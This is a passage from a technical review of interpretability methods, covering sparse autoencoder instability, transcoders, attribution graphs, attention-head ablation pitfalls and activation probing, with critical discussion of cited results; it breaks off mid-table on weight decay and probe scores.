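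Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries and more active entries reduced it. Older SAEs with a penalty on total activity agreed more than TopK SAEs. Studies of these older SAEs on GPT-2 had reported that more than 90% of entries were shared. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reported that its training runs were robust to the seed, though it compared only two runs.

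Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the objective's many local minima. They recommend treating an SAE as a useful way to divide activation space rather than a complete list of the features a network uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see which entries disappear between runs. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most entries reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. The average isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because the model and dictionary size differ and the matching rule used only decoder directions.

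Removing the stable entries, those that reappeared, harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable entries, which were active less than half as often. Descriptions of unstable entries mentioned fragments of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable entries are more than noise. They occupy a similar region of activation space in each run, but the SAEs divide that region differently, much as many different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. However, the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space, or more than 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so some overlap between runs would occur by chance. Better evidence comes from a classifier that learned to recognise unstable directions in one run and did almost as well in another.

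They also built new SAEs from the entries that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs, so some of the instability can be avoided without losing much reconstruction accuracy. Agreement between runs still doesn't show that an entry is part of the network's computation, because several SAEs could consistently find the same curve in the data even if the network doesn't use it.

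Stability within a single SAE can also fall as reconstruction improves. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether the same entries stayed active. When they raised the number of entries allowed to be active at once from 32 to 128, the average rate at which rarely used entries stayed active fell from 65% to 50%, while reconstruction error in their largest dictionary fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Dictionary size made little difference.

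The cause was the cutoff between active and inactive entries. With 128 places, the entries just above and below the cutoff had almost equal scores for 54% of inputs, compared with 10% with 32 places. A small change in wording could then swap them. Adding a training term that penalised such swaps raised the reliability of rare entries by 8.8 percentage points and barely changed the reconstruction. Some of the lost entries may have tracked particular words, so they should have switched off when the wording changed.

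### A language model with known units

Artificial vectors have known answers but no network behind them, while ordinary language models have no answer key. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tried to combine the advantages of both. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories and built sparsity into the network itself. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active affect the output for any input:

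y = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Here x is the MLP's input and y is its output. Each row of V_in determines when one neuron is active, and the matching column of V_out, called its value vector, is what that neuron adds to the residual stream. The output is therefore a sum of eight known vectors, the kind of decomposition an SAE is trained to find. The neurons are also easy to describe. They scored 0.87 in an automated test, while those of an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well scored 0.61.

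The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third of the five MLPs. Both had 8,192 entries with eight active at a time, and differed only in their input:

- SAE: ŷ = W_dec TopK(W_enc y)
- Transcoder: ŷ = W_out TopK(W_in x)

The SAE ended with a higher normalised error than the transcoder (0.038 compared with 0.010), even though its task looks easier because it receives the vector it has to rebuild. It also recovered the true units less well. The average cosine similarity between each true value vector and the closest vector in the learned dictionary was 0.465 for the SAE and 0.709 for the transcoder.

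Neither result is close to full recovery. The transcoder's average cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the SAE's 0.465 to about 62 degrees. A dictionary of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would score about 0.24 if the true vectors were spread evenly. The transcoder's score exceeds that baseline by about twice as much as the SAE's does.

The transcoder has an important advantage, because it has the same form as the layer it imitates. A perfect copy of the MLP is one of the solutions it can learn. To answer this objection, the researchers changed the number of active entries and the sparsity rule so that the forms no longer matched exactly. The table gives averages over three seeds:

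| Sparsity rule | SAE error | Transcoder error | SAE similarity | Transcoder similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The transcoder stayed ahead in every case, but this only partly addresses the objection. All the transcoders still multiply x by a matrix, keep a few of the results and add up the matching vectors, which is nearly what the MLP does. Testing a layer with a different structure would be more convincing.

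In the table, the transcoder with four active entries and the SAE with 16 have almost the same error (0.024 and 0.025), but the transcoder's similarity is 0.661 and the SAE's is 0.469. Better reconstruction therefore can't fully explain the transcoder's lead. Korznikov and colleagues attribute it to the objective, since an SAE can use any convenient set of vectors to rebuild y, while a transcoder has to reproduce how y depends on x.

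The SAE's encoder may also contribute. W_dec could equal V_out, the correct dictionary, but the encoder would then have to identify which eight of 8,192 vectors produced a given set of 256 numbers. It may be impossible to do this accurately with one matrix multiplication and a cutoff. Fixing W_dec at the true vectors and training only the encoder would test this. If the error fell below 0.036, ordinary training would have missed a better solution. If the error rose, the SAE's design and objective would favour a wrong dictionary over the right one.

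### Tracing an addition

The best evidence that sparse dictionaries can recover a computation in a large model also comes from transcoders. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, using a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature in this transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

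The transcoder made it possible to draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. The nodes are the active features, and each connection shows how much one feature contributes to another. The calculation holds the attention patterns fixed at their values on that prompt, so each contribution is a product of activations and weights. Extra nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

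For the prompt 36 + 59, the graph had two main routes. One combined features for numbers near 36 and near 60 into a rough sum in the low 90s. The other used only the last digits. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" fed into one for sums ending in 5. Together the two routes gave 95.

To find out what each feature did, the researchers plotted its activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Features for the size of the sum appeared as diagonal bands, and features for pairs of last digits appeared as regular grids of points. These plots resemble Xu's tables of responses, and reading them also depends on knowing that the task is addition, but the transcoder found the features before anyone arranged the inputs.

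The researchers confirmed the last-digit route by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the feature for 6 plus 9 disrupted the last digit of the answer. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the last digit from 5 to 8, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. The same feature was active in other settings, such as tables of measurements where the next entry depended on a hidden addition, and interventions also changed the model's predictions there.

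These interventions are stronger evidence for the feature's role than a readable description would be, because they predicted a specific wrong answer. They don't show that the graph is complete. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model brought the two numbers together. The researchers also reported that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

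### Counting towards a line break

In a second study of the same model, the features are real but a list of them is a clumsy description. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives words and parts of words, not individual characters. It has to work out how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

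A sparse dictionary contained a family of features for the count. Each feature was active over a range of positions in the line, and neighbouring ranges overlapped. Averaging the residual stream for each count gave a smooth curve in about six dimensions. The features divided this curve into overlapping sections, as in Chughtai and Bushnaq's example of the 500 segments.

Some attention heads rotated the curve for the current character count so that it lined up, with an offset, with the curve for the line width. The match was strongest when the line was nearly full. This step is easier to understand as one rotation of a curve than as separate connections between features for many pairs of count and width. Later layers represented the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary could separate the cases where the word fits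 from those where it doesn't.

The researchers tested the curve directly. Removing the few dimensions that contained it mainly harmed predictions where a line break came next. Moving the activations to the part of the curve for a different count changed the model's prediction of a line break accordingly. Certain character strings, such as "@@", also disrupted the heads that do the counting and altered the prediction, though this result tests the role of the heads more than the shape of the curve.

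This is milder than the failures on artificial data. The researchers used the features to find the right part of the model, then found the simpler description by studying how the features were arranged. The case fits Bushnaq's more general point in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the features a network uses don't have to form a dictionary for its activations.

Modular addition raises the same difficulty. An SAE could cover each circle in Nanda and colleagues' network with entries for short arcs. Each entry would have a correct description, such as "numbers near this position", and the reconstruction could be excellent, but the list would not show that the network adds angles.

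### The objective, the training and the question

A failure comes from the objective if it would remain even if training found the best possible solution. The red squares and the unused curve are failures of this kind, because the misleading dictionary is the sparser or more accurate one. The transcoder's lead in the Sparse Transformer probably comes from the objective too, given how far apart the two methods were at equal error, but the encoder needs to be tested separately.

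Training and design explain more of the failure on artificial data with equally common items. TopK recovered almost the entire dictionary, so the data contained enough information to identify it, but the other three types learned something else. The loss of rare features under paraphrase is similar, since an added training term partly fixed it. Seed dependence has both causes. Runs can differ because many dictionaries score almost equally well on the objective, but selecting entries that recur across runs produces a more stable dictionary with almost the same reconstruction.

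Other failures come from using an SAE to answer the wrong question. Good descriptions of features in a random network show that the features follow something in the text, but not what the network learned. A list of features for a line's length shows which counts the model distinguishes, but not how it compares a count with a width. Xu's overlap test is another example, since even a perfect SAE could fail it.

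Transcoders are better suited than sparse autoencoders to describing a computation, but they would not have solved Xu's problem, because the ones in these studies approximate MLPs and Xu's edge directions lie entirely in the attention weights. An attribution graph that holds attention fixed would also leave out much of what Xu measured. Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest decomposing the weights themselves, which is a separate method.

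## Head attribution: when an algorithm sits in a few attention heads

Xu's head-purity test measured where the attention weights moved during training. A more common form of head attribution, ablation, removes heads from a trained network and measures how much worse it performs. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) ablated heads in a language model with 51 million parameters. Removing four of its 128 heads destroyed most of its ability to look up a code word. The failure on modular arithmetic therefore doesn't extend to every task, although ablation has its own pitfalls.

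### Removing a single head

Each head in an attention layer produces a short vector, and the layer joins these vectors end to end. An output matrix then converts the joined vector into the layer's contribution to the residual stream, so each number in that contribution can depend on every head.

A correct ablation takes these steps:

1. Run the network on a set of test inputs and record its performance, for example the log-probability it gives to the right answer.
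2. Run it again on the same inputs, but replace the chosen head's section of the joined vector before the output matrix acts on it.
3. Let the rest of the network process the altered result as usual.
4. Subtract the new performance from the old and average over the inputs.
5. Do the same for randomly chosen heads, to see how much damage any removal causes.

The replacement in step 2 must be made in the right place. Suppose a layer has two heads, and the output matrix turns their results into (3, 3) and (1, −1), so the layer adds their sum, (4, 2), to the residual stream. Without the first head, it would add (1, −1). Setting the first number of the layer's output to zero instead gives (0, 2), which removes part of each head's contribution and leaves the rest.

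Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this error in an existing program and compared the wrong and corrected versions on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The model read four common words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the two versions' estimates of each head's effect had a correlation of 0.057, and the five heads each version ranked most important didn't overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five again didn't overlap. Huang doesn't estimate how many published studies contain the error, but it is easy to make, and hard to notice because the faulty program still produces a plausible ranking.

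Log-probability registers damage from a removal that accuracy can miss. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying questions correctly, and with accuracy that high, a removal can make the model less confident without changing any answer. In a separate arithmetic test, it answered no questions correctly, so its accuracy couldn't fall any further.

With the corrected method, Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, cutting its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for heads drawn at random from the whole model and 0.051 for heads drawn at random from the same layers as the chosen five. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched their average.

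These heads clearly matter, but they may not be copying heads. Huang's figures imply that removing them also lowered the log-probability of the right arithmetic answers by about 0.27, two-thirds of the drop on the copying task. The difference between the tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and a rerun with 500 examples weakened the evidence further (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage can affect almost everything the model does later.

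### What to put in the head's place

Huang used zero ablation, which replaces each head's output with zero. This can make a head look more important than it is. A head almost never outputs exactly zero during training, so later layers may react to the unfamiliar input as well as to the missing information. Suppose a head outputs 6 for one type of prompt and 4 for another. Replacing both with the average, 5, removes the difference between the prompts. Replacing them with 0 also removes the average, which later layers may depend on even though it is the same for both types of prompt.

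Mean ablation has the opposite weakness, because it keeps whatever the test prompts have in common. If all the prompts follow one template, a head that responds to the template gives nearly the same output each time, so replacing that output with its average changes little. Patching in the head's output from an altered prompt is an even narrower test, because it covers only what differs between the two prompts.

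Huang didn't repeat the audit with mean ablation. Xu used zero ablation for the retrieval and induction experiments below and mean ablation for the composed tasks, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable.

### Backup heads and heads with several jobs

If two heads can each supply the same information, the model fails only when both are removed. Testing heads one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

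Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, saw signs of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, the model completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". To stop this by suppressing features for the names of aunts and uncles inside the attention calculation, the researchers had to intervene in about 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the attention of all the other heads fixed. They think this is because a head in a later layer starts attending to the name when an earlier one stops, but they did not test this further.

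A head can also perform more than one function. The score that determines where a head attends is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If a sparse autoencoder describes each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. Kamath and colleagues used this to add the attention step that attribution graphs leave out. In a prompt that mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ended in "Aunt Mary", two pairs independently directed attention to "Sue". One linked "Mary" to the word after "Mary", and the other linked two features for names of aunts and uncles. Removing the whole head would not separate these contributions.

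Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for separate functions inside the heads of GPT-2 small. Singular value decomposition writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction and writes to one output direction (v and u, or the reverse, depending on how the matrix is written). The researchers multiplied each part by a number between 0 and 1, and trained these numbers to keep the model's predictions close to the original while using as few parts as possible. In the matrices that produce outputs, they replaced the discarded share of each part with values from an altered prompt, so the procedure resembles patching at a finer scale.

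One task was indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". Keeping about 9% of the directions lowered accuracy from 0.79 to 0.70. On another task, the model must give a later year than one mentioned earlier. With under 5% of the directions kept, the exact-match score was only 0.33, so the claim that pruning has "minimal impact" doesn't hold for every task.

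In a head known to copy names, one direction separated names from action words such as "went" and "gave". Another responded most strongly to names, especially on first mention, and a third responded to the first word of the text. These descriptions are based on what activates each direction, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established each direction's causal role. The decomposition also forces the directions to be perpendicular, but the model's real functions don't have to be.

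*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) found that attention in the Pythia heads used for the same name task generally depended on fewer singular directions by the end of training. This suggests that some of the structure inside heads develops through learning.

### Looking up a code word

Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model on simple stories mixed with retrieval examples. Each retrieval example contained a secret code, which was one of 512 words, followed by filler and then a request for the code. The model has 8 layers with 16 heads each, and Xu trained it from six random seeds.

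To find candidate heads, Xu recorded each head's output at the question in 2,000 examples and calculated how many dimensions these outputs filled, using the same effective rank formula as in the activation test on modular arithmetic. In seed 42, four first-layer heads went from about 2 dimensions at step 400 to between 22 and 25 by step 1,000, just as the model learned the task. The largest change in any other head was 12 dimensions.

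At first the heads gave almost the same output for every example. The rise occurred because they began attending to the code word, which made their output vary with it. Each of the four put 14% to 27% of its attention on the code word, while no other head in that layer put more than about 6% there. In modular arithmetic, Xu had treated a high effective rank as a sign that the disturbance was diffuse. Here a high rank marked the heads that mattered, so effective rank is hard to interpret without knowing what varies.

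The method requires examples of the task and the position where the model answers, so it uses more information about the task than Xu's description of it as needing no labels suggests.

The ablations for seed 42 at step 4,000 gave these results:

| Heads removed from the first layer | Retrieval accuracy | Error on ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.71 |
| The four chosen heads | 0.151 | 1.82 |
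| The most important of the four | 0.596 | 1.73 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 | 1.80 |
| All 16 heads | 0.129 | 3.96 |

The four other heads are a good comparison because removing them hurt performance on ordinary text almost as much but did not reduce retrieval accuracy. Removing the chosen heads one at a time lowered retrieval accuracy by 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.25, or about 0.37 in total, while removing them together lowered it by 0.69, so they evidently partly compensate for one another. The remaining accuracy of 0.13 to 0.15 is well above the 0.002 expected from guessing among 512 words, and Xu doesn't explain where it comes from.

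Each seed gave a different set of four to six heads. In seed 42 they were all in the first layer, and in the other five seeds they were in the last three layers. Heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so a difference in head indices means little, but the difference in layers shows that separately trained networks can solve the task at different depths.

Xu tabulates the ablations for only two of the six seeds, and the results for seed 271 are less clear. Removing its own four heads lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273, while removing random heads from the same layers left it at 0.518. But removing the four first-layer heads identified in seed 42 lowered accuracy to 0.251, even though the spectral measure had not identified them in this network. Xu concludes that both networks use those four heads. That would be an odd coincidence, because head 14 in one network has no connection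 to head 14 in another. Removing any four first-layer heads might have done the same damage, but the table doesn't include that comparison. The result also contradicts the caption of the paper's summary figure, which describes removing another seed's heads as harmless.

The retrieval result shows that ablation can find a small group of heads without guessing in advance which ones matter. It can't be compared directly with the head-purity test, because the two papers don't apply both methods to the same network. The weight changes that built the retrieval ability could have been spread over many heads, even though the finished ability depends heavily on four.

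### Induction heads in larger models

Induction heads perform a similar lookup, copying what followed the current token (a word or part of a word) earlier in the sequence. Xu tested them on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair A B and ending in A, so that the correct next token was B. Xu selected the heads that, at the final A, gave the position of B at least 50 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, and removed them as a group.

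| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. In the smaller Pythia 410M, removing 11 of 384 heads reduced accuracy from 3.7% to zero.

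The starting scores limit what these drops can show. Removing the heads reduces OLMo 1B's correct sequences from 20 to 1. Those heads account for the rare successes, but the model fails on 99% of the sequences even with all its heads. The test's difficulty probably explains the failures, because GPT-2 small, with an eighth as many parameters, scored 99.5% on Huang's easier copying task.

The comparisons with random heads also provide limited reassurance. In OLMoE, removing random heads produced almost three-quarters of the full drop, which Xu attributes to the many heads in those layers that do related work. In Pythia 1B, Xu tried larger random sets, and one of them raised accuracy from 4% to 36%. Accuracy across eight more random draws ranged from 0.65% to 28%, and Xu could not find the reason. The model can evidently score much higher on this test than it normally does, and a single random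 comparison is too unstable to interpret.

Two other results are stronger. Removing six heads from a 124-million-parameter model of the GPT-2 type reduced its score from 16.1% to 0.85%, while removing a random set reduced it to 10.6%. Most of the effect came from the three induction heads among the six. At points in ordinary web text where the next word had occurred before, removing OLMoE's four heads reduced accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads did.

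In the 124-million-parameter model, the same five heads passed the attention threshold before and after Xu continued training it on a different collection of web text. The heads that perform induction can therefore stay the same while the model keeps learning.

The spectral measure worked less well on its own in these models. In Pythia 410M, its top 30 candidates included only 3 of the 11 induction heads. Removing its top six heads cut accuracy by 43%, so Xu needed the attention test to find the complete group. One of the 11 heads attended mainly to the first token of the text, yet removing it alone halved the induction score, so it is another head with more than one function.

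Even a complete group of heads performs only one step of the computation. In all three larger models, removing eight or nine heads that attend to the previous token also reduced the induction score to between 0% and 0.3%. Those heads record at each position which token came before, and the induction heads use this record to find the right position to attend to.

### Heads that look right and do something else

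Choosing heads by their attention patterns assumes that a head looking at the relevant word helps with the answer. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this assumption on four tasks that combine several steps, using the same three models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the name task when Xu replaced different groups of heads with their average outputs:

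| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models prefer the right name to the wrong one on more than 99% of the prompts, but their most important heads have different attention patterns. In Pythia, the heads that attended to the right name were needed only when the heads that attended to the repeated name were also removed. Removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points and made the model prefer the wrong name on average.

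Accuracy also did not reflect an effect in OLMoE. Removing the heads that attended to the repeated name barely changed accuracy, but it cut the correct name's logit lead from 3.95 to 0.95, which is the loss of confidence that Huang warned about.

The clearest mismatch came from a task in which Pythia was told two people's cities and then had to name the city of one of them. It answered 49% of these questions correctly. When Xu removed the five heads that seemed to attend most to the right city, accuracy rose to 86.4%. Removing any one of the five alone also raised accuracy, by 13 to 23 points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points.

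Four of these five heads mainly attended to the first token, and Xu suggests that the signal they added interfered with the answer. After excluding such heads, Xu found another five whose removal lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where it ruled out the heads that performed the task. Xu now recommends testing every selected head individually. This would have revealed the problem in Pythia, but it can miss backup heads, so researchers also need to ablate heads in groups.

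Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main group of heads with a similar effect. This is slightly too strong, because on the city task, removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by similar amounts in OLMo (32 points) and OLMoE (38 points). Each model also comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between models could be due to the random seed.

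### Changes spread over every head

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu reported the whole-layer change in the Dyck networks, which track bracket depth and have four heads per layer. For each head, Xu took one block from the query matrix and one from the key matrix, multiplied them in both orders, and measured the size of the difference. The difference began near 1.0 in all four heads, fell to between 0.32 and 0.35 by step 600, and ended below 0.03. Without weight decay, it stayed above 0.94.

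The measurements don't rule out a specialised head. Weight decay shrinks every head, and if both blocks shrink to 58% of their original size, the measure falls to a third without any other change. The blocks also contain only a quarter of each head's query and key weights. Xu reports no ablation of the heads in this task, so one head could still perform most of the computation.

A function that involves many units can still be separable from others. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks that had learned 11 simple cognitive tasks. They looked for two parts of a network's activity such that removing one harmed only one task and removing the other harmed only a different task. In networks with a smooth activation function (tanh), the best separation by individual neurons scored 0.08. When a part could be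 a combination of neurons, the score rose to 0.37 for perpendicular combinations and 0.47 for more general ones.

These results concern neurons, but the same reasoning applies to heads. A function could depend on a particular combination of several heads' outputs even if no single head specialises in it. Neither a ranking of heads nor Xu's head-purity score would reveal such a combination.

### What makes a task local to heads

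Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists types of heads that researchers have identified by patching. Many of these heads find a position by its content, including induction heads, heads that copy names, and heads that retrieve facts from long texts. A task is therefore more likely to depend on a few heads when the model has to find the relevant position separately for each input, as it does with the code word.

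Modular addition doesn't require this. The two numbers are always in the same places, and Yildirim's networks learned the task with attention fixed at equal weights. Bracket depth is similar. It equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, and any head can get most of the information needed by averaging over the earlier positions, so none has to specialise.

The task is only part of the explanation, however. All three larger models scored 99.6% on choosing a later year. When Xu removed the five heads in each model that attended most to the starting year, accuracy fell by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and less than 1 in OLMo. Architecture, training data and chance can all affect whether a network concentrates a function in a few heads or has several ways to compute the same answer.

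Small changes to the tasks could test how much the search for a position matters. Researchers could always put the code word in the same place, which should make retrieval depend less on particular heads. They could also scatter the two numbers of a modular addition among filler words, which should make a few heads essential for finding the numbers. Ablating those heads would show where the model finds them, but the addition itself might still happen mostly in the MLP.

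## Activation probing: information that is present and information that is used

Ablating a head shows whether a network depends on it without identifying the information the head carries. A probe can show that a layer's activations contain a particular quantity, but not that any later layer uses it.

### A readable quantity that the network ignores

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. The first layer copies them and the second computes the output:

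h = (x₁, x₂)

y = 3h₁ + 0h₂

A linear probe with the weights (0, 1) reads x₂ from h with perfect accuracy, including on new examples. However, changing x₂ cannot affect y, because the second layer multiplies it by zero. The probe describes h correctly, but including x₂ in an account of how the network computes y would be a mistake.

Large networks probably contain a lot of unused information. Layers pass on much of their input whether or not later layers use it, which is why Heap and colleagues found readable word features in random networks. In a transformer, information an early layer has already used may also stay in the residual stream until the end.

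### Control tasks

A high score can also come from the probe's own ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined this using probes for parts of speech, which had to give every word in a sentence one of 45 tags. Their check has four steps:

1. Train the probe on the real tags and record its accuracy.
2. Give each distinct word a random tag, and use the same tag every time the word occurs.
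3. Train the same type of probe on the random tags. It can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

They applied it to activations from ELMo, a language model of the time:

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
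| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helps it memorise. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

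Control tasks are still a standard baseline, as Barez and colleagues note in their 2026 review. Researchers also adapt them to test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on where in the reasoning the state comes from, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

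However, the baseline can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe, since the activations may contain the information the control task requires.

Another way to check a probe is to run it on an untrained network. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) trained small transformers on symbols generated by a process with four hidden states. The best possible predictor keeps track of how likely each state is, and a linear probe recovered these probabilities with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.93 in the easiest version of the task and 0.78 in the hardest. But the probe did about as well on untrained transformers of the same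 design, and better still on the last four symbols alone. The trained networks predicted almost as well as possible, so they must have computed something similar to these probabilities, but the probe's score wasn't evidence that they had.

X also replaced activations with their average for a chosen hidden state. In the easiest version, this moved the network's predictions towards those appropriate for that state, while using the average for a wrong state moved them away. In the hardest version, the right and wrong averages had almost the same effect, although the linear probe still explained 78% of the variation.

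### Removing what the probe reads

Control tasks and untrained networks don't show whether a network uses a quantity. A more direct test is to delete the quantity and see whether performance suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the property and delete the directions it uses from the activations.
2. Train a new probe on what remains, delete its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
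3. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure its performance.
4. Delete the same number of random directions for comparison.

The researchers tested BERT, a language model whose activations have 768 dimensions, just before its word-prediction step. Without any deletion, it predicted 94% of words correctly. (The words were visible in the input, which made the task easy.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
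|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The last row is the clearest case of readable but unused information. A probe identified the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet deleting this information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT may still have used it in earlier layers. The result also depends on the task. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, the same deletion lowered performance by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for a random deletion.

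The drop in the first row is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations, because deleting 738 of 768 directions ruins the model no matter which ones are deleted.

A common shortcut for testing whether a network needs a quantity is to delete only the direction that the first probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example of why this fails. Suppose a layer stores a quantity q twice, as h = (q, q), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, q), from which a new probe can still read q perfectly. The deletion makes performance collapse if the next layer reads the first copy, but has no effect if it reads the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs q, because the layer still contains it.

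Jiang recommends training a new probe after deleting a direction. In every case Jiang checked, the new probe recovered the original accuracy. In a transformer tracking bracket depth, deleting one direction reduced the network's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe still decoded the depth without error.

Deleting many directions gave clearer results. When Jiang deleted 32 of the 128 directions in this transformer's first layer, the transformer lost 83% of its margin over chance, compared with 4% for 32 random directions. On two other tasks, one of them tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd, deleting a single direction had removed at most 5% of the margin, while repeated deletion usually removed between 78% and 98%.

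Some of this effect is unavoidable, because the probed quantity in Jiang's tasks is the answer itself, and on the two tasks other than brackets the deletion usually took place in the last layer, where little computation remains that could restore the answer. The first-layer result for brackets is better evidence. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. One network still solved its task after the accuracy of linear probes had fallen to chance, so the information probably survived in another form.

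### Bracket depth after grokking

Xu's Dyck networks, trained to track bracket depth, show how a linear probe can do worse while the network keeps working. Xu used only 50 sequences for training and 5,000 for testing.

After grokking, the linear probe's R² for depth fell from 0.98 to an average of 0.86 over three seeds, while the small nonlinear probe still reached 0.99. Xu also reports late linear scores of 0.71 and 0.67, which are hard to reconcile with the stated spread of 0.01 between seeds unless they were measured at different points in training.

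The activations were easier to read in the network that only memorised its training sequences. Its linear score was 0.95, against 0.71 for the network that generalised. Its average activations for different depths were 150 times further apart, and a single direction accounted for 81% of their variation, compared with 34%. A linear probe also classified the current bracket as opening or closing much better in the memorising network (0.99 against 0.30). Using these scores to decide which network had learned the rule would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

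The cause was weight decay, as Xu showed by continuing to train a grokked network at four different levels of it:

| Weight decay | Test accuracy | Linear probe R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.973 | 0.987 |
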